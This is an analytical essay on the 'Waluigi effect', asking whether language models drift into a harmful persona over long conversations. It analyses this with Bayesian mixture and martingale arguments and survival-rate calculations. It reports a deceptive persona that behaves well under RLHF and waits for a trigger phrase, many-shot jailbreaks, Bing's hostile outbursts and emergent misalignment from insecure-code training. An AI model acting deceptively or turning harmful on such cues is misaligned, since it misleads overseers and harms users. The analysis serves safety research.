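# How imperfect prediction undermines the argument that language models converge on a well-behaved persona

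## Language models as predictors of many possible speakers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), called the context, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes such a model as a conditional probability distribution over the next token given the tokens so far. Most of the argument about personas is based on that description.

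To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. This is called sampling, and a long text produced by repeating it is called a rollout. The network processes sampled tokens the same way as typed ones, so from the second token onwards it predicts partly from its own output.

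Developers train a language model in two phases. In the first, pre-training, they adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives high probability to each next token in an enormous body of mostly human-written text. The resulting base model can already serve as a crude assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early method that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful "Assistant" before the user's question and let the model continue with the Assistant's next turn. This is in-context learning, because only the context changes and the weights stay the same.

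In post-training, developers train the model further on dialogues between a user and the Assistant, reinforcing the responses they want and suppressing others. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score responses and developers train the model to produce responses that score highly.

### Prediction and the author behind the text

The people who wrote the training text disagree about many things, and the text rarely states who believed what. A predictor still has to account for these differences, because what people write next depends on who they are. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an example. Suppose a model has generated half a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas have some property, and the next token sampled is "sentient". A plausible continuation now has to fit a writer who believes that rutabagas are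 sentient, even though that belief is false and hardly anyone in the training data holds it.

Andreas also built a toy version using an imagined encyclopedia with three kinds of author in equal numbers: some believe a set of propositions A, some believe a different set B, and some believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, one author per article, and trained a small recurrent network on them without author labels. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, most of the network's own articles did not. Of all its articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only the author who believes everything. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles,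 the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. So the network had learned the author's type as a hidden variable, and that variable influenced what it wrote.

Real text doesn't come from such a clearly defined set of authors, and Andreas acknowledges that real models do much worse. His paper begins with a GPT-3 sample that no coherent author would have written, in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died but then remembers her always making it.

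A persona, in the sense this whole subject needs, is a pattern of speaking and acting that a language model can attribute to the author of a text and continue. It may belong to a real person, a fictional villain or a chatbot. With z standing for a persona, the prediction becomes a mixture:

$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{context})=\sum_z P(\text{next}\mid\text{context},z)\;P(z\mid\text{context})$$

The first factor is the probability that persona z would write this next token. The second is the probability that z is writing, given the text so far. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for human dialogue, with an integral in place of the sum, in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. They argue that a base model approaches this formula as its data becomes representative and its training fully converges.

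Describing a language model as a predictor of many possible speakers does not require assuming that the network stores a list of personas. *R²A* (2026) splits an agent's output into selecting a persona and enacting it, but offers this as a description of behaviour and does not require separate modules. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the model represents its characters explicitly.

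Shanahan and colleagues insist that the model does not commit to one character in advance. Their analogy is the game of 20 questions, in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues note that a hidden scratchpad where the model writes the object down would fix this. Personas behave like the objects in the game. Each line of dialogue rules some out or makes them less probable, and those that remain all contribute to the next prediction.

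### Updating on one line of dialogue

Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, write out where the second factor of the mixture comes from. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(z\mid\text{context})\;\propto\;P(z)\times\prod_i P(\text{token}_i\mid\text{earlier tokens},z)$$

P(z) is the prior, the probability of the persona before any text has appeared. The product is the likelihood, the probability that this persona would have written exactly the text in the context. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities of all the personas sum to one gives the posterior.

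In a simple example with two personas, the good persona always replies politely, while the harmful one replies politely half the time and abusively the other half. The prior probabilities are 0.8 for the good persona and 0.2 for the harmful one, or odds of 4 to 1. A polite reply has a likelihood of 1 under the good persona and 0.5 under the harmful one, so seeing one doubles the odds to 8 to 1 and raises the probability of the good persona from 0.8 to about 0.89. The probability that the next reply is abusive falls from 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to about 0.056.

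Updates are easier to track in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two personas' probabilities. In base 2, odds of 4 to 1 are log odds of 2 and odds of 8 to 1 are log odds of 3, so the polite reply added 1. Under Bayes' rule, every piece of evidence adds or subtracts its own amount, so the log odds after a long conversation are the starting log odds plus the sum of those amounts.

Baker and colleagues state that the formula is exact for a trained transformer, the usual architecture of language models, when its training sequences really came from a prior over hidden sources and the training had infinite data, infinite capacity and perfect optimisation. Their experiments use small transformers trained on sequences from a prior they chose and therefore know. Nobody chose the prior over personas in internet text, so it can't be known in the same way.

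*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gave a language model lists of first-person statements from a single persona and tracked its internal state against reference vectors for several personas. By the end of the lists, the weight on the correct persona averaged 0.96 over three personas. This shift was in the right direction, but we can't tell whether it was the right size, because without a known prior there is no exact posterior to compare it with.

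Real language models only approximate an ideal predictor, which applies Bayes' rule exactly, loses no information, and has its outputs sampled from exactly the probabilities it assigns.

### The Waluigi claim

The dispute started with a blog post, Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023). Waluigi is the evil counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. The name caught on quickly, and by late May Fortune (2023) was explaining it to business readers.

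The first of Nardo's two claims is much easier to accept than the second. It is that once a developer has trained or prompted a model to have some good property, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite out of it. Her example is a chatbot that hates croissants. In the prompt, Alice tells Bob that he would never eat one, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. Anyone who read this exchange at the start of a novel would suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants and will later rebel, so a good predictor of text should also assign real probability to that outcome.

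Nardo gave several reasons why evoking a persona also evokes its opposite. Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that people there discuss them. Specifying which of a character's traits matter takes a lot of information, but reversing those traits takes very little more. Stories also often pair a hero with a villain who has the opposite traits. These are all reasons to give the harmful persona a decent prior probability, and they are consistent with the mixture formula.

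Nardo's other claim, which she labelled a conjecture, is that models end up in the harmful persona and stay there. The argument goes like this:

1. The harmful persona is pretending to be good, so it can write any line that the good persona would write. Polite lines never rule it out.
2. The good persona would never write certain lines that the harmful persona might.
3. The prediction mixes both personas, so at each step there is some chance that sampling produces one of those lines.
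4. When that happens the good persona's probability drops to nothing, and no later politeness can restore it.
5. Therefore a long enough conversation ends with the harmful persona.

The asymmetry in steps 1 to 4 is real and can be large. In the toy example, even if the good persona is abusive once in a thousand replies, one abusive reply moves the log odds by about 9 towards the harmful persona, while a polite reply moves them back by only 1, so it takes about nine polite replies to undo one abusive one. The problem is step 5, because each polite reply also lowers the chance of an abusive one. Critics of the post objected to that step almost at once.

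Nardo had little evidence from actual behaviour. She pointed to transcripts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which in early 2023 threatened some users and declared its love to others. In those transcripts, the chatbot switched from polite to hostile and never switched back. But people had collected the conversations because they went wrong, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often conversations go wrong or recover.

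She also argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback would not help, because a harmful persona that behaves well while someone is watching gives the same answers as a good one, earns the same scores, and so survives the training. This argument is about what post-training does to the prior, and it can be right even if step 5, the conjecture about long conversations, is wrong.

### The persona selection model

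The fullest current statement of the persona view is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in February 2026. They credit the ideas to Andreas, Shanahan and others. In their account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training then works like evidence about one of them, the Assistant. Training on a response gives more weight to hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted it and less to those that predicted the opposite.

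The persona view explains some otherwise bizarre results. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models also began to express a wish to harm humans. On this view, secretly adding security holes to someone's code is evidence of malice, and a malicious speaker would be malicious in other contexts too. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code is no longer evidence of malice, and the broad misbehaviour goes away.

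Post-training leaves a distribution over Assistants rather than a single fixed one. This matters in long conversations because, as *The persona selection model* states, the context keeps conditioning this distribution while the model is running. Its example is the many-shot jailbreak, in which a user fills the prompt with fake exchanges where the Assistant complies with harmful requests. In Bayesian terms, these exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

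*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) provides some more direct evidence of such updating. In the study, a model under its ordinary prompt read text written by a model playing a role. The reading model gave the text's tokens low probability at first, but the probabilities then rose towards those from a model that had the role in its prompt from the start. The paper calls the Bayesian interpretation speculative. Growing familiarity with a topic or style might also raise the probabilities, so the result is consistent with a shift away from the Assistant but does not prove one.

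Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. At one extreme, the trained network is a neutral simulation engine, and any goals evident in its output are the character's. At the other, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training might have created a simple mechanism that switches between personas to serve a goal none of them has.

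One of their tests makes the strict form of the first extreme hard to defend. They wrote a user message saying that a coin flip would decide Claude Sonnet 4.5's task, with heads giving it a dice problem and tails a script for poisoning a city's water supply. They cut the message off just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across many versions of the test, the underlying base model stayed near even odds. If a model were purely predicting text, we would not expect it to favour the result that spares the Assistant an unpleasant task.

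Kang and colleagues go further. They argue that post-training makes the personality part of z largely independent of the context, which removes much of a base model's ability to take on whatever character the text suggests. If they are right, a few rude lines should harm an assistant's behavior less than the mixture formula implies, and a few hundred polite lines should improve it less. Their measurements support only the weaker claim that post-training narrows a model's range of voices. They compared seven open models before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training, and found that the tuned versions gave much higher probability to their own text than to text written by people. The many-shot jailbreak is a fairly strong sign that the context still matters.

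Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, expresses confidence that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave. It expresses much less confidence that personas fully explain that behavior or that they will stay important as post-training grows.

The persona view gives reason for hope as well as worry. If an assistant's good behaviour is evidence about who is speaking, then each good line should make a hidden harmful persona less probable, and an ideal predictor would become steadily safer as a conversation went on. A real model is a trained approximation with limited memory, and it reads text that it wrote itself, so it may not become safer in the same way.

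## Why an ideal Bayesian predictor would settle on the persona it observes

Nardo argued that because each reply carries some chance of a switch, a switch must eventually happen. One commenter on her post replied that this follows only if the good persona has zero prior probability. Otherwise, each good reply makes it a little more likely that the harmful behaviour will never appear. Another commenter agreed and expressed the point as a small calculation.

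### The A/B example

The good persona always outputs A, and the harmful one outputs A or B with equal probability. Before any text appears, each persona has probability one half.

Like a polite reply in the earlier example, every A doubles the odds in favour of the good persona. After n A's those odds are 2ⁿ to 1, which gives

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid n\text{ A's})=\frac{1}{1+2^n}$$

The switching risk, the probability that the next output is B, is half of that.

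| A's so far | Probability of the harmful persona | Probability that the next output is B | Chance of getting this far without a B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.563 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.516 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 |

The last column falls towards one half but never below it. A B is always possible at the next step, but its probability shrinks so fast that the chance of ever seeing one is one half.

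With the earlier prior of 0.2 for the harmful persona, the same reasoning gives a 0.20 chance that an abusive reply ever appears, even in an endless conversation.

Nardo conceded in the comments that these transitions aren't inevitable. Her critics conceded that the calculation assumes a perfect predictor, and that her conclusion might still hold for some kinds of imperfect ones. One reply gave the example of a model that can see only its last ten outputs.

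### Sampling step by step is the same as choosing once

An ideal predictor produces exactly the same texts with the same frequencies whether it picks a persona at the start and sticks to it or keeps both personas as possibilities and samples again at every step.

Write Q for the predictor's probabilities. Its probability for the next token is the probability of the text with that token divided by the probability of the text without it. Multiplying these fractions along a whole text cancels everything except the last numerator:

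$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} Q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})=Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid z)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the text if someone draws one persona from the prior and lets it write the whole text. For the text AAB, multiplying the step-by-step probabilities gives 3/4 × 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/16. Choosing the persona once gives the same result. Only the harmful persona can write AAB. It is chosen with probability 1/2, and its three coin flips produce AAB with probability 1/8, so the text has probability 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16.

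Another commenter made the same observation about a Bayesian mixture of two computer programs, one printing random bits and the other only zeros. When sampled bit by bit, the mixture prints zeros forever half the time. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) attributes a general version to the mathematician Joseph Doob, who showed in 1949 that uncertainty about a hidden parameter is equivalent to uncertainty about the whole infinite sequence of observations. Similarly, the chatbot in the game of 20 questions never picks an object, but if it predicts ideally, each possible game occurs as often as it would if the chatbot had picked one.

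An ideal predictor does not get safer on average as it generates more text. In the A/B example, the first output is A with probability 3/4, which lowers the harmful persona's probability to 1/3, and B with probability 1/4, which raises it to 1. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as before the output. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis that collects many of the results on sequence prediction, proves that this average stays the same at every step for any Bayesian mixture when the text is drawn from that mixture. Rollouts that stay good do get safer, but the ones that switch raise the average back to its starting value. The prior alone determines what share of endless rollouts belongs to each persona.

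### How much evidence a reply carries, and how often it misleads

In the A/B example each A is worth one bit of evidence, meaning that it doubles the odds. For other pairs of personas the amount varies from reply to reply. Its average, when persona P is writing and the alternative is persona R, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,R)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{R(x)}$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two personas give every possible reply the same probability, so on average the evidence favours the persona that is writing. When each reply depends on earlier ones, the same formula applies with probabilities conditional on the text so far.

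KL divergence isn't symmetric, and Nardo's asymmetry reappears here. Suppose the good persona slips and outputs B once in a thousand replies, while the harmful persona outputs A and B equally often. Each reply then gives an average of 0.99 bits of evidence for the good persona when it is writing, and about 4 bits against it when the harmful persona is writing. A subtler harmful persona is much harder to rule out. If it outputs B only once in a hundred replies and the good persona never does, each A is worth 0.0145 bits, so it takes 69 A's to double the odds in favour of the good persona.

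*Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) explains KL divergence through gambling, an interpretation it credits to a 1956 report by J. L. Kelly. Suppose a bookmaker sets odds from the harmful persona's probabilities, and a gambler bets on each output according to the good persona's. If the gambler starts with one coin, her wealth after n outputs is the likelihood ratio

$$M_n=\frac{P_{\text{good}}(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P_{\text{harmful}}(x_1,\dots,x_n)}$$

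If the good persona is writing, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth grows on average by the KL divergence per output. If the harmful persona is writing, the bookmaker's odds are fair, so she can't expect to gain. In the A/B example, this amounts to betting on a fair coin, where she doubles her money on every A and loses all of it on a B.

A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives a proof for posterior odds that takes only a few lines, and the same steps work here:

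$$E_{\text{harmful}}[M_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n]=M_n\sum_x P_{\text{harmful}}(x)\,\frac{P_{\text{good}}(x)}{P_{\text{harmful}}(x)}=M_n$$

Given the text so far, the ratio of the good persona's probability for a continuation to the harmful persona's averages one when the harmful persona is writing. Weighting each ratio by the harmful persona's probability cancels that probability, leaving the good persona's probabilities, which sum to one. This requires only that the harmful persona could write anything the good one could.

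A gambler in a fair game is unlikely ever to become very rich. Jean Ville made this precise in 1939, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) recounts. For any α between 0 and 1,

$$P_{\text{harmful}}\Big(\sup_n M_n\ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\Big)\le\alpha$$

The supremum covers the whole text, however long, so a harmful persona has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever producing evidence of 1,000 to 1 that it is good. In the A/B example, the bound is exact at powers of two. Evidence of 1,024 to 1 takes ten A's in a row, which the harmful persona produces with probability 1/1,024.

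For a good persona that slips once in a thousand replies, the inequality also limits the probability that its text ever produces evidence of 4 to 1 for the harmful persona to at most 25%. A direct calculation gives about 0.7%, because the ratio reaches 4 only if a slip occurs in roughly the first seven replies, and a slip that early usually pushes the ratio far above 4. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* calls the inequality "quite tight" in practice, while *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) describes its threshold as potentially crude. The second description is more accurate when a single abusive line can be decisive evidence.

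### The convergence theorems

Doob's consistency theorem of 1949 proves, under fairly strict conditions, a result that the argument so far does not establish. With probability one, the posterior concentrates around the true parameter as observations accumulate. The theorem assumes that the true parameter is drawn at random from the prior, that the observations are independent draws from the distribution that parameter specifies, and that different parameters specify different distributions. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof.

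Critics object that the theorem guarantees success only on a set of parameters with prior probability one. If someone puts the whole prior on a single value, the theorem still applies, but the posterior is wrong whenever the true value is different. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior makes the set of exceptions very small. With a finite or countable list of personas, each with positive probability, there are no exceptions, because a set with prior probability one must include every persona on the list.

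The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because what someone writes in a conversation depends on what came before. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) shows that a theorem of Doob's type can fail even for independent observations if their distributions differ. If each reply carries much less evidence than the one before, the total can stay finite, and the posterior then never becomes certain.

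David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a result in 1962 that needs no independence. They compared a predictor Q with a true source P and required absolute continuity: any event that Q gives probability zero must also have probability zero under P. Then, with P-probability one,

$$\sup_{E}\big|\,Q(E\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)-P(E\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\big|\to 0$$

where E ranges over all events, including events about the infinite future. A Bayesian mixture meets the condition for every persona in it with positive weight w, because it gives any text at least w times the probability that this persona gives it.

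*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* applies the theorem to the problem of how anyone could learn that all ravens are black after seeing only some of them. If all ravens are black and the predictor's prior allows for the true source, its probability for "all ravens are black" tends to one. "This speaker will never output B" is a claim of the same kind. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition on the prior, called absolute continuity, is essentially necessary.

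Doob's theorem implies that the predictor identifies the persona, while Blackwell and Dubins's implies only that its predictions become correct. If two personas always write the same things, the posterior may stay split between them forever even though the predictions are perfect.

*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) cautions that, on a Bayesian reading, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem concerns only a forecaster's own beliefs. She is certain that the forecasts will converge, but her prior may be wrong about the world. This is a serious restriction for someone forecasting the weather. It doesn't apply to a rollout from an ideal predictor, because the program samples the text from the predictor's own probabilities, which are therefore the true distribution. In a conversation, though, this holds only for the assistant's messages, since the user's messages are not sampled from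 the predictor.

### What the argument assumes

1. The good persona has positive prior probability. If it starts at zero, no text can raise it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of an agent who is certain from the outset that a quantity is 0 and therefore never learns that it is anything else.
2. The personas differ in observable behaviour, and keep differing often enough for evidence to accumulate. Otherwise the odds stop moving.
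3. The personas do not change. If a speaker can turn from good to harmful halfway through, early replies are a poor guide to later ones.
4. Updating is exact. If replies move the log odds by more or less than Bayes' rule requires, sampling step by step no longer matches choosing a persona once.
5. Memory is unlimited, so the first reply counts as much as the latest.
6. Sampling is faithful. The program draws each token with the probability that the predictor gave it.

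Even with exact updating, unlimited memory and faithful sampling, the personas themselves can defeat a predictor.

### Limits that bind even an ideal predictor

Suppose the harmful persona outputs A until the user types a certain phrase, and then outputs B. Before the phrase appears, both personas give every reply the same probability, so each A is no evidence for either one. If the two personas start out equally likely, the chance of a B when the phrase appears is one half, whether that happens after ten replies or ten thousand. A long record of good behaviour no longer lowers the harmful persona's probability, though it still doesn't raise it above the prior.

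One reply in the thread under Nardo's post argued that the harmful personas to worry about are deceptive ones that each wait for a different phrase before misbehaving, because pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback would already have eliminated anything that misbehaves half the time. Another commenter thought that good behaviour would at first provide some evidence against a deceptive persona, but that new evidence would become harder to find, so the good persona's probability might level off at, say, 0.8.

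The convergence theorems are compatible with this, because Blackwell and Dubins's theorem covers only the futures that the true source generates. If nobody ever types the phrase, the predictions are correct, but the theorem doesn't guarantee correct predictions of what would have followed it.

A partial reply is that few writers conceal a character perfectly. As one commenter observed, authors who plan a twist tend to leave subtle clues. The absence of clues is therefore slight evidence against a hidden villain, and this evidence adds up over a long text if the predictor can keep track of it. How much this helps depends on how good the disguise is, which can't be determined from the toy example.

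Another commenter asked why the prior should include a persona that behaves well forever. A prior that seems to allow for many ways a speaker might choose the next token may still give probability zero to any particular pattern of behaviour over all time.

Suppose harmfulness is a matter of degree, and the predictor spreads its prior evenly over every possible rate of B's between 0 and 1. A rate of exactly zero has zero prior probability because it is a single point. After n A's in a row, the probability that a B comes next is 1/(n+2), by Laplace's rule of succession. That probability keeps shrinking, but the probability of getting n A's in a row is 1/(n+1), which also shrinks toward zero, so a B eventually comes with probability one. Nardo's conclusion therefore holds here even though every update is exact.

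It returns in a much milder form, however. If a B appears after 100 A's, the probability that the next output is also B is 2/103, or about 2%. The predictor has learned that this speaker slips very occasionally, so it keeps predicting mostly A's and doesn't collapse into a harmful persona. Reserving even 1% of the prior for a speaker who never outputs B raises the chance of never seeing a B from zero to 1%, and after 98 A's in a row that speaker is as probable as all the others together. It is unknown whether post-training reserves any weight for an Assistant that never misbehaves. This may not matter much, since an assistant that slips once in a million replies would satisfy most people.

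The last limit is that an ideal predictor can be confident and wrong. *The Need for an External Observer* (Corielli, 2026) describes a source of 0s and 1s with two hidden regimes. In one regime the digits strictly alternate, and in the other each digit is a fair coin flip. The predictor has the exact rules of both regimes but observes only the digits. If it gives the alternating regime probability π, it gives the next alternation probability (1+π)/2. If the coin regime happens to produce an alternating run and π is 0.9, the predictor gives another alternation a probability of 95%, when the true probability is 50%. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.29 bits, while the coin's is 1 bit.

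If we write A for an alternation and B for a repeat, this is the A/B example, except that the hidden regime can change from one digit to the next. The confident error corresponds to a harmful persona that has happened to output a run of A's. Corielli takes the misleading run as given and proves that the predictor will then be overconfident, which is true whenever π is above zero. He does not address how often such runs occur. For personas that stay fixed, Ville's inequality gives an upper bound on the probability of misleading evidence, and this bound is inversely proportional to the strength of the evidence.

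For the unlucky cases, Corielli considers an outside signal about the regime, such as a tool's output or a human check, that is right with probability γ. A signal pointing to the coin regime makes it more probable than the alternating regime only if γ is greater than π. With π at 0.9, a signal that is right 80% of the time still leaves the alternating regime with a probability of 69%. The predictor must also have learned what the signal means, and some of the overconfidence remains unless the signal is always right.

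## When a small risk per step adds up to an eventual switch

An ideal predictor's switching risk shrinks so quickly that half of all A/B rollouts never switch. A real model's risk might shrink more slowly, or stop shrinking at some small value. Whether Nardo's conclusion would then hold depends on how the risks at successive steps add up.

### The summed-risk test

Let hₜ be the switching risk at step t. To get through n steps without a switch, a rollout has to get through each one in turn, so the probability of doing so is

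$$S_n=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t)$$

The probability that a rollout has not switched after n steps never rises as n grows. If it levels off above zero, some rollouts never switch. If it approaches zero, a switch is certain in the limit.

The sum of the risks decides between the two. Since 1 − h is never more than e⁻ʰ,

$$S_n\le e^{-(h_1+h_2+\dots+h_n)}$$

so if the sum grows without bound, Sₙ goes to zero. If the sum is finite, then from some step onwards the remaining risks total less than one half. The chance that any of them comes to pass is at most their total, so a rollout that has got that far has at least an even chance of never switching. It also has some chance of getting that far, provided no single step carries a risk of exactly 1.

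When the risk at each step is small, Sₙ, the chance of no switch in n steps, is close to e^(−R), where R is the sum of the risks. The chance of a switch is about 1% when R is 0.01, about 50% when R is 0.69, and more than 99% when R is 5.

This is elementary probability applied to the dispute over Nardo's post, not a published theorem about language models. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the same product for failures of agents, language models that carry out tasks through repeated actions. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves a theorem about generated text, in which earlier errors make the survival probability decay faster. But that theorem concerns errors in a task, and it assumes that every step has at least some fixed chance of a ruinous token.

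Wang and colleagues point out that hₜ is an average over the histories that have survived to step t, so it can fall even when the risk for each persona stays constant. An ideal A/B rollout is equivalent to picking one persona at the start, so the risk at every step is 0 for the good persona and one half for the harmful one. The average falls only because the harmful rollouts drop out of it.

### The ideal case

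In the A/B example the risk soon halves at almost every step, and the risks sum to about 0.632.

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that if a Bayesian mixture gives prior probability w to a source that produces one fixed endless text, the risks of departing from that text add up to at most ln(1/w). The bound holds because the mixture gives that text probability at least w, however long it gets. When w is one half, the bound is 0.693, slightly above the true sum.

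The same step works for a good persona whose replies vary, as long as it never switches. If such a persona has prior probability w, the mixture's probability of no switch is at least w at every length, so an ideal predictor passes the test whenever w is above zero. But a predictor that passes can still be unsafe. If w is 1%, the risks could total as much as 4.6, and up to 99% of rollouts could switch.

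### A constant floor

If the risk at each step never falls below some fixed value, as might happen when a model can use only a limited amount of past evidence, the sum of these risks grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. The probability that a switch has occurred then approaches 1 as the text gets longer, however small the fixed value is.

At a constant switching risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, 99% of rollouts reach 100 steps without switching, 90% reach 1,000 and 37% reach 10,000. Only about 1 in 22,000 reaches 100,000.

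Such a floor would be hard to detect in short runs. In the A/B example, the ideal predictor's risk of switching at each step falls below 1 in 10,000 after thirteen A's. If a real model's risk matched the ideal down to 1 in 10,000 and then stopped falling, 49.6% of its rollouts would reach 100 steps without a switch, compared with 50% for the ideal predictor. By 10,000 steps, the model's share would fall to 18%, while the ideal predictor's would still be 50%. To be 95% confident that the floor is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need to see about 30,000 steps without a switch, all from the part of the rollout where the ideal risk is negligible.

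A better-known version of this argument concerns mistakes in general. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts that Yann LeCun and others argued that if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, only 37% of 100-token answers will be fully correct, and much longer answers will almost certainly contain a mistake. The paper replies that long outputs do stay coherent and that models often correct themselves midway. It proposes that a small number of key tokens account for most of the risk, while the error rate of the rest goes to zero.

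That reply helps only if the key tokens become rarer as the text gets longer. If one token in every hundred carries a fixed risk of a switch, the summed risk still grows in proportion to length, just a hundred times more slowly than if every token carried that risk. A persona may be similar, since most words in a polite response give little opportunity for abuse, but each new request creates another opportunity.

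### A risk that keeps falling, but slowly

A risk that falls in proportion to 1/tᶜ, where t is the step number, lies between these cases. Its sum over all steps is finite if c is greater than 1 and infinite if c is 1 or less. The table shows the share of rollouts without a switch when the risk at the first step is 1%.

| How the risk falls | After 100 steps | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 | Never switch |
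|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (c = 0) | 36.6% | almost none | almost none | none |
| c = 0.5 | 83.0% | 13.7% | almost none | none |
| c = 1 | 94.9% | 90.7% | 86.6% | none |
| c = 1.5 | 97.6% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 97.4% |

With c = 1, a switch is certain in the limit, but half the rollouts switch only after around 10³⁰ steps. With c = 0.5, half switch after about 1,250 steps. Both values of c fail the test, but only c = 0.5 would be a practical concern in a real system.

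The predictor with a uniform prior over the rate of B's is exactly on the boundary, because its risk of 1/(n+2) corresponds to a c of 1. After 1,000 A's, it gives a 99% chance that the next ten outputs are all A, but only a 50% chance that the next thousand are.

If the predictor reserves some of its prior for a speaker who never outputs B, the risks per step can add up to a finite total, and an eventual switch is no longer certain. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives the risk of a B after n A's as 1/(n+2)² when this speaker gets half the prior. After 100 A's, that risk is about 1 in 10,400, compared with 1 in 102 without the reserved prior.

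For real models, c has to be measured. The closest data that show even a rough shape are about failed tasks. They come from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on tasks with known human completion times.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. He withdrew this as the default assumption in February 2026 because of a new analysis of METR's data, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

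In that analysis, Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the risk rise or fall as a power of time. The fitted risk fell over time for every model. The value of c was between about 0.1 and 0.4 for the best models and about 0.63 for humans. At c = 0.4, an agent that completes half of tasks of a given length would complete about 6% of tasks ten times as long, compared with 0.1% under a constant risk.

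These values all fail the test, but any Weibull fit would, because a Weibull curve always has c below 1. METR's own curve fits the data about equally well, and its risk falls with c approaching 1 on very long tasks, so it also implies that every agent eventually fails. The data compare different tasks instead of following one long run, and Hamilton notes that longer tasks are usually harder. The data also give no estimate of c for personas.

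### How long real runs are

Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per step gives a 0.1% chance of a switch in ten steps. They also cite Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business whose runs exceed 20 million tokens. Keeping the chance of a switch below 1% over that many tokens would require an average risk of no more than about 1 in 2 billion per token. Any claimed risk therefore needs a unit, since a risk of 1 in 10,000 per token is much higher than the same risk per reply.

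Small risks can add up over texts of ordinary length too. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) looked for tokens that a model might have sampled and that would have sharply changed the probabilities of its final answers. Each such token was fairly unlikely, but for most of the texts studied, the chance of sampling at least one before the end was above 80%. The paper measured changes of answer, which need not involve a change of persona.

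### If the model can switch back

So far only the first switch has counted. Nardo's argument needs more than that, because it also claims that the harmful persona stays. Suppose instead that at each step a good rollout turns harmful with probability a, and a harmful one turns good again with probability b. If x is the share of rollouts that are harmful at one step, the share at the next is

$$x'=(1-b)\,x+a\,(1-x)$$

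The share stops changing when as many rollouts turn harmful as turn good, which happens at

$$x=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If the onset rate a is 1 in 10,000 per step and there is no recovery, every rollout eventually becomes harmful. With the same a, the long-run share of harmful rollouts is 50% if the recovery rate b is also 1 in 10,000, 9% if b is 1 in 1,000, and 0.1% if b is 1 in 10. Doubling b lowers the share exactly as much as halving a.

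Recovery makes little difference if it usually takes much longer than the rollout. A harmful spell lasts 1/b steps on average. If the switching and recovery rates are both 1 in 10,000 per step, 9.1% of rollouts that started good are harmful after 1,000 steps, compared with 9.5% without recovery.

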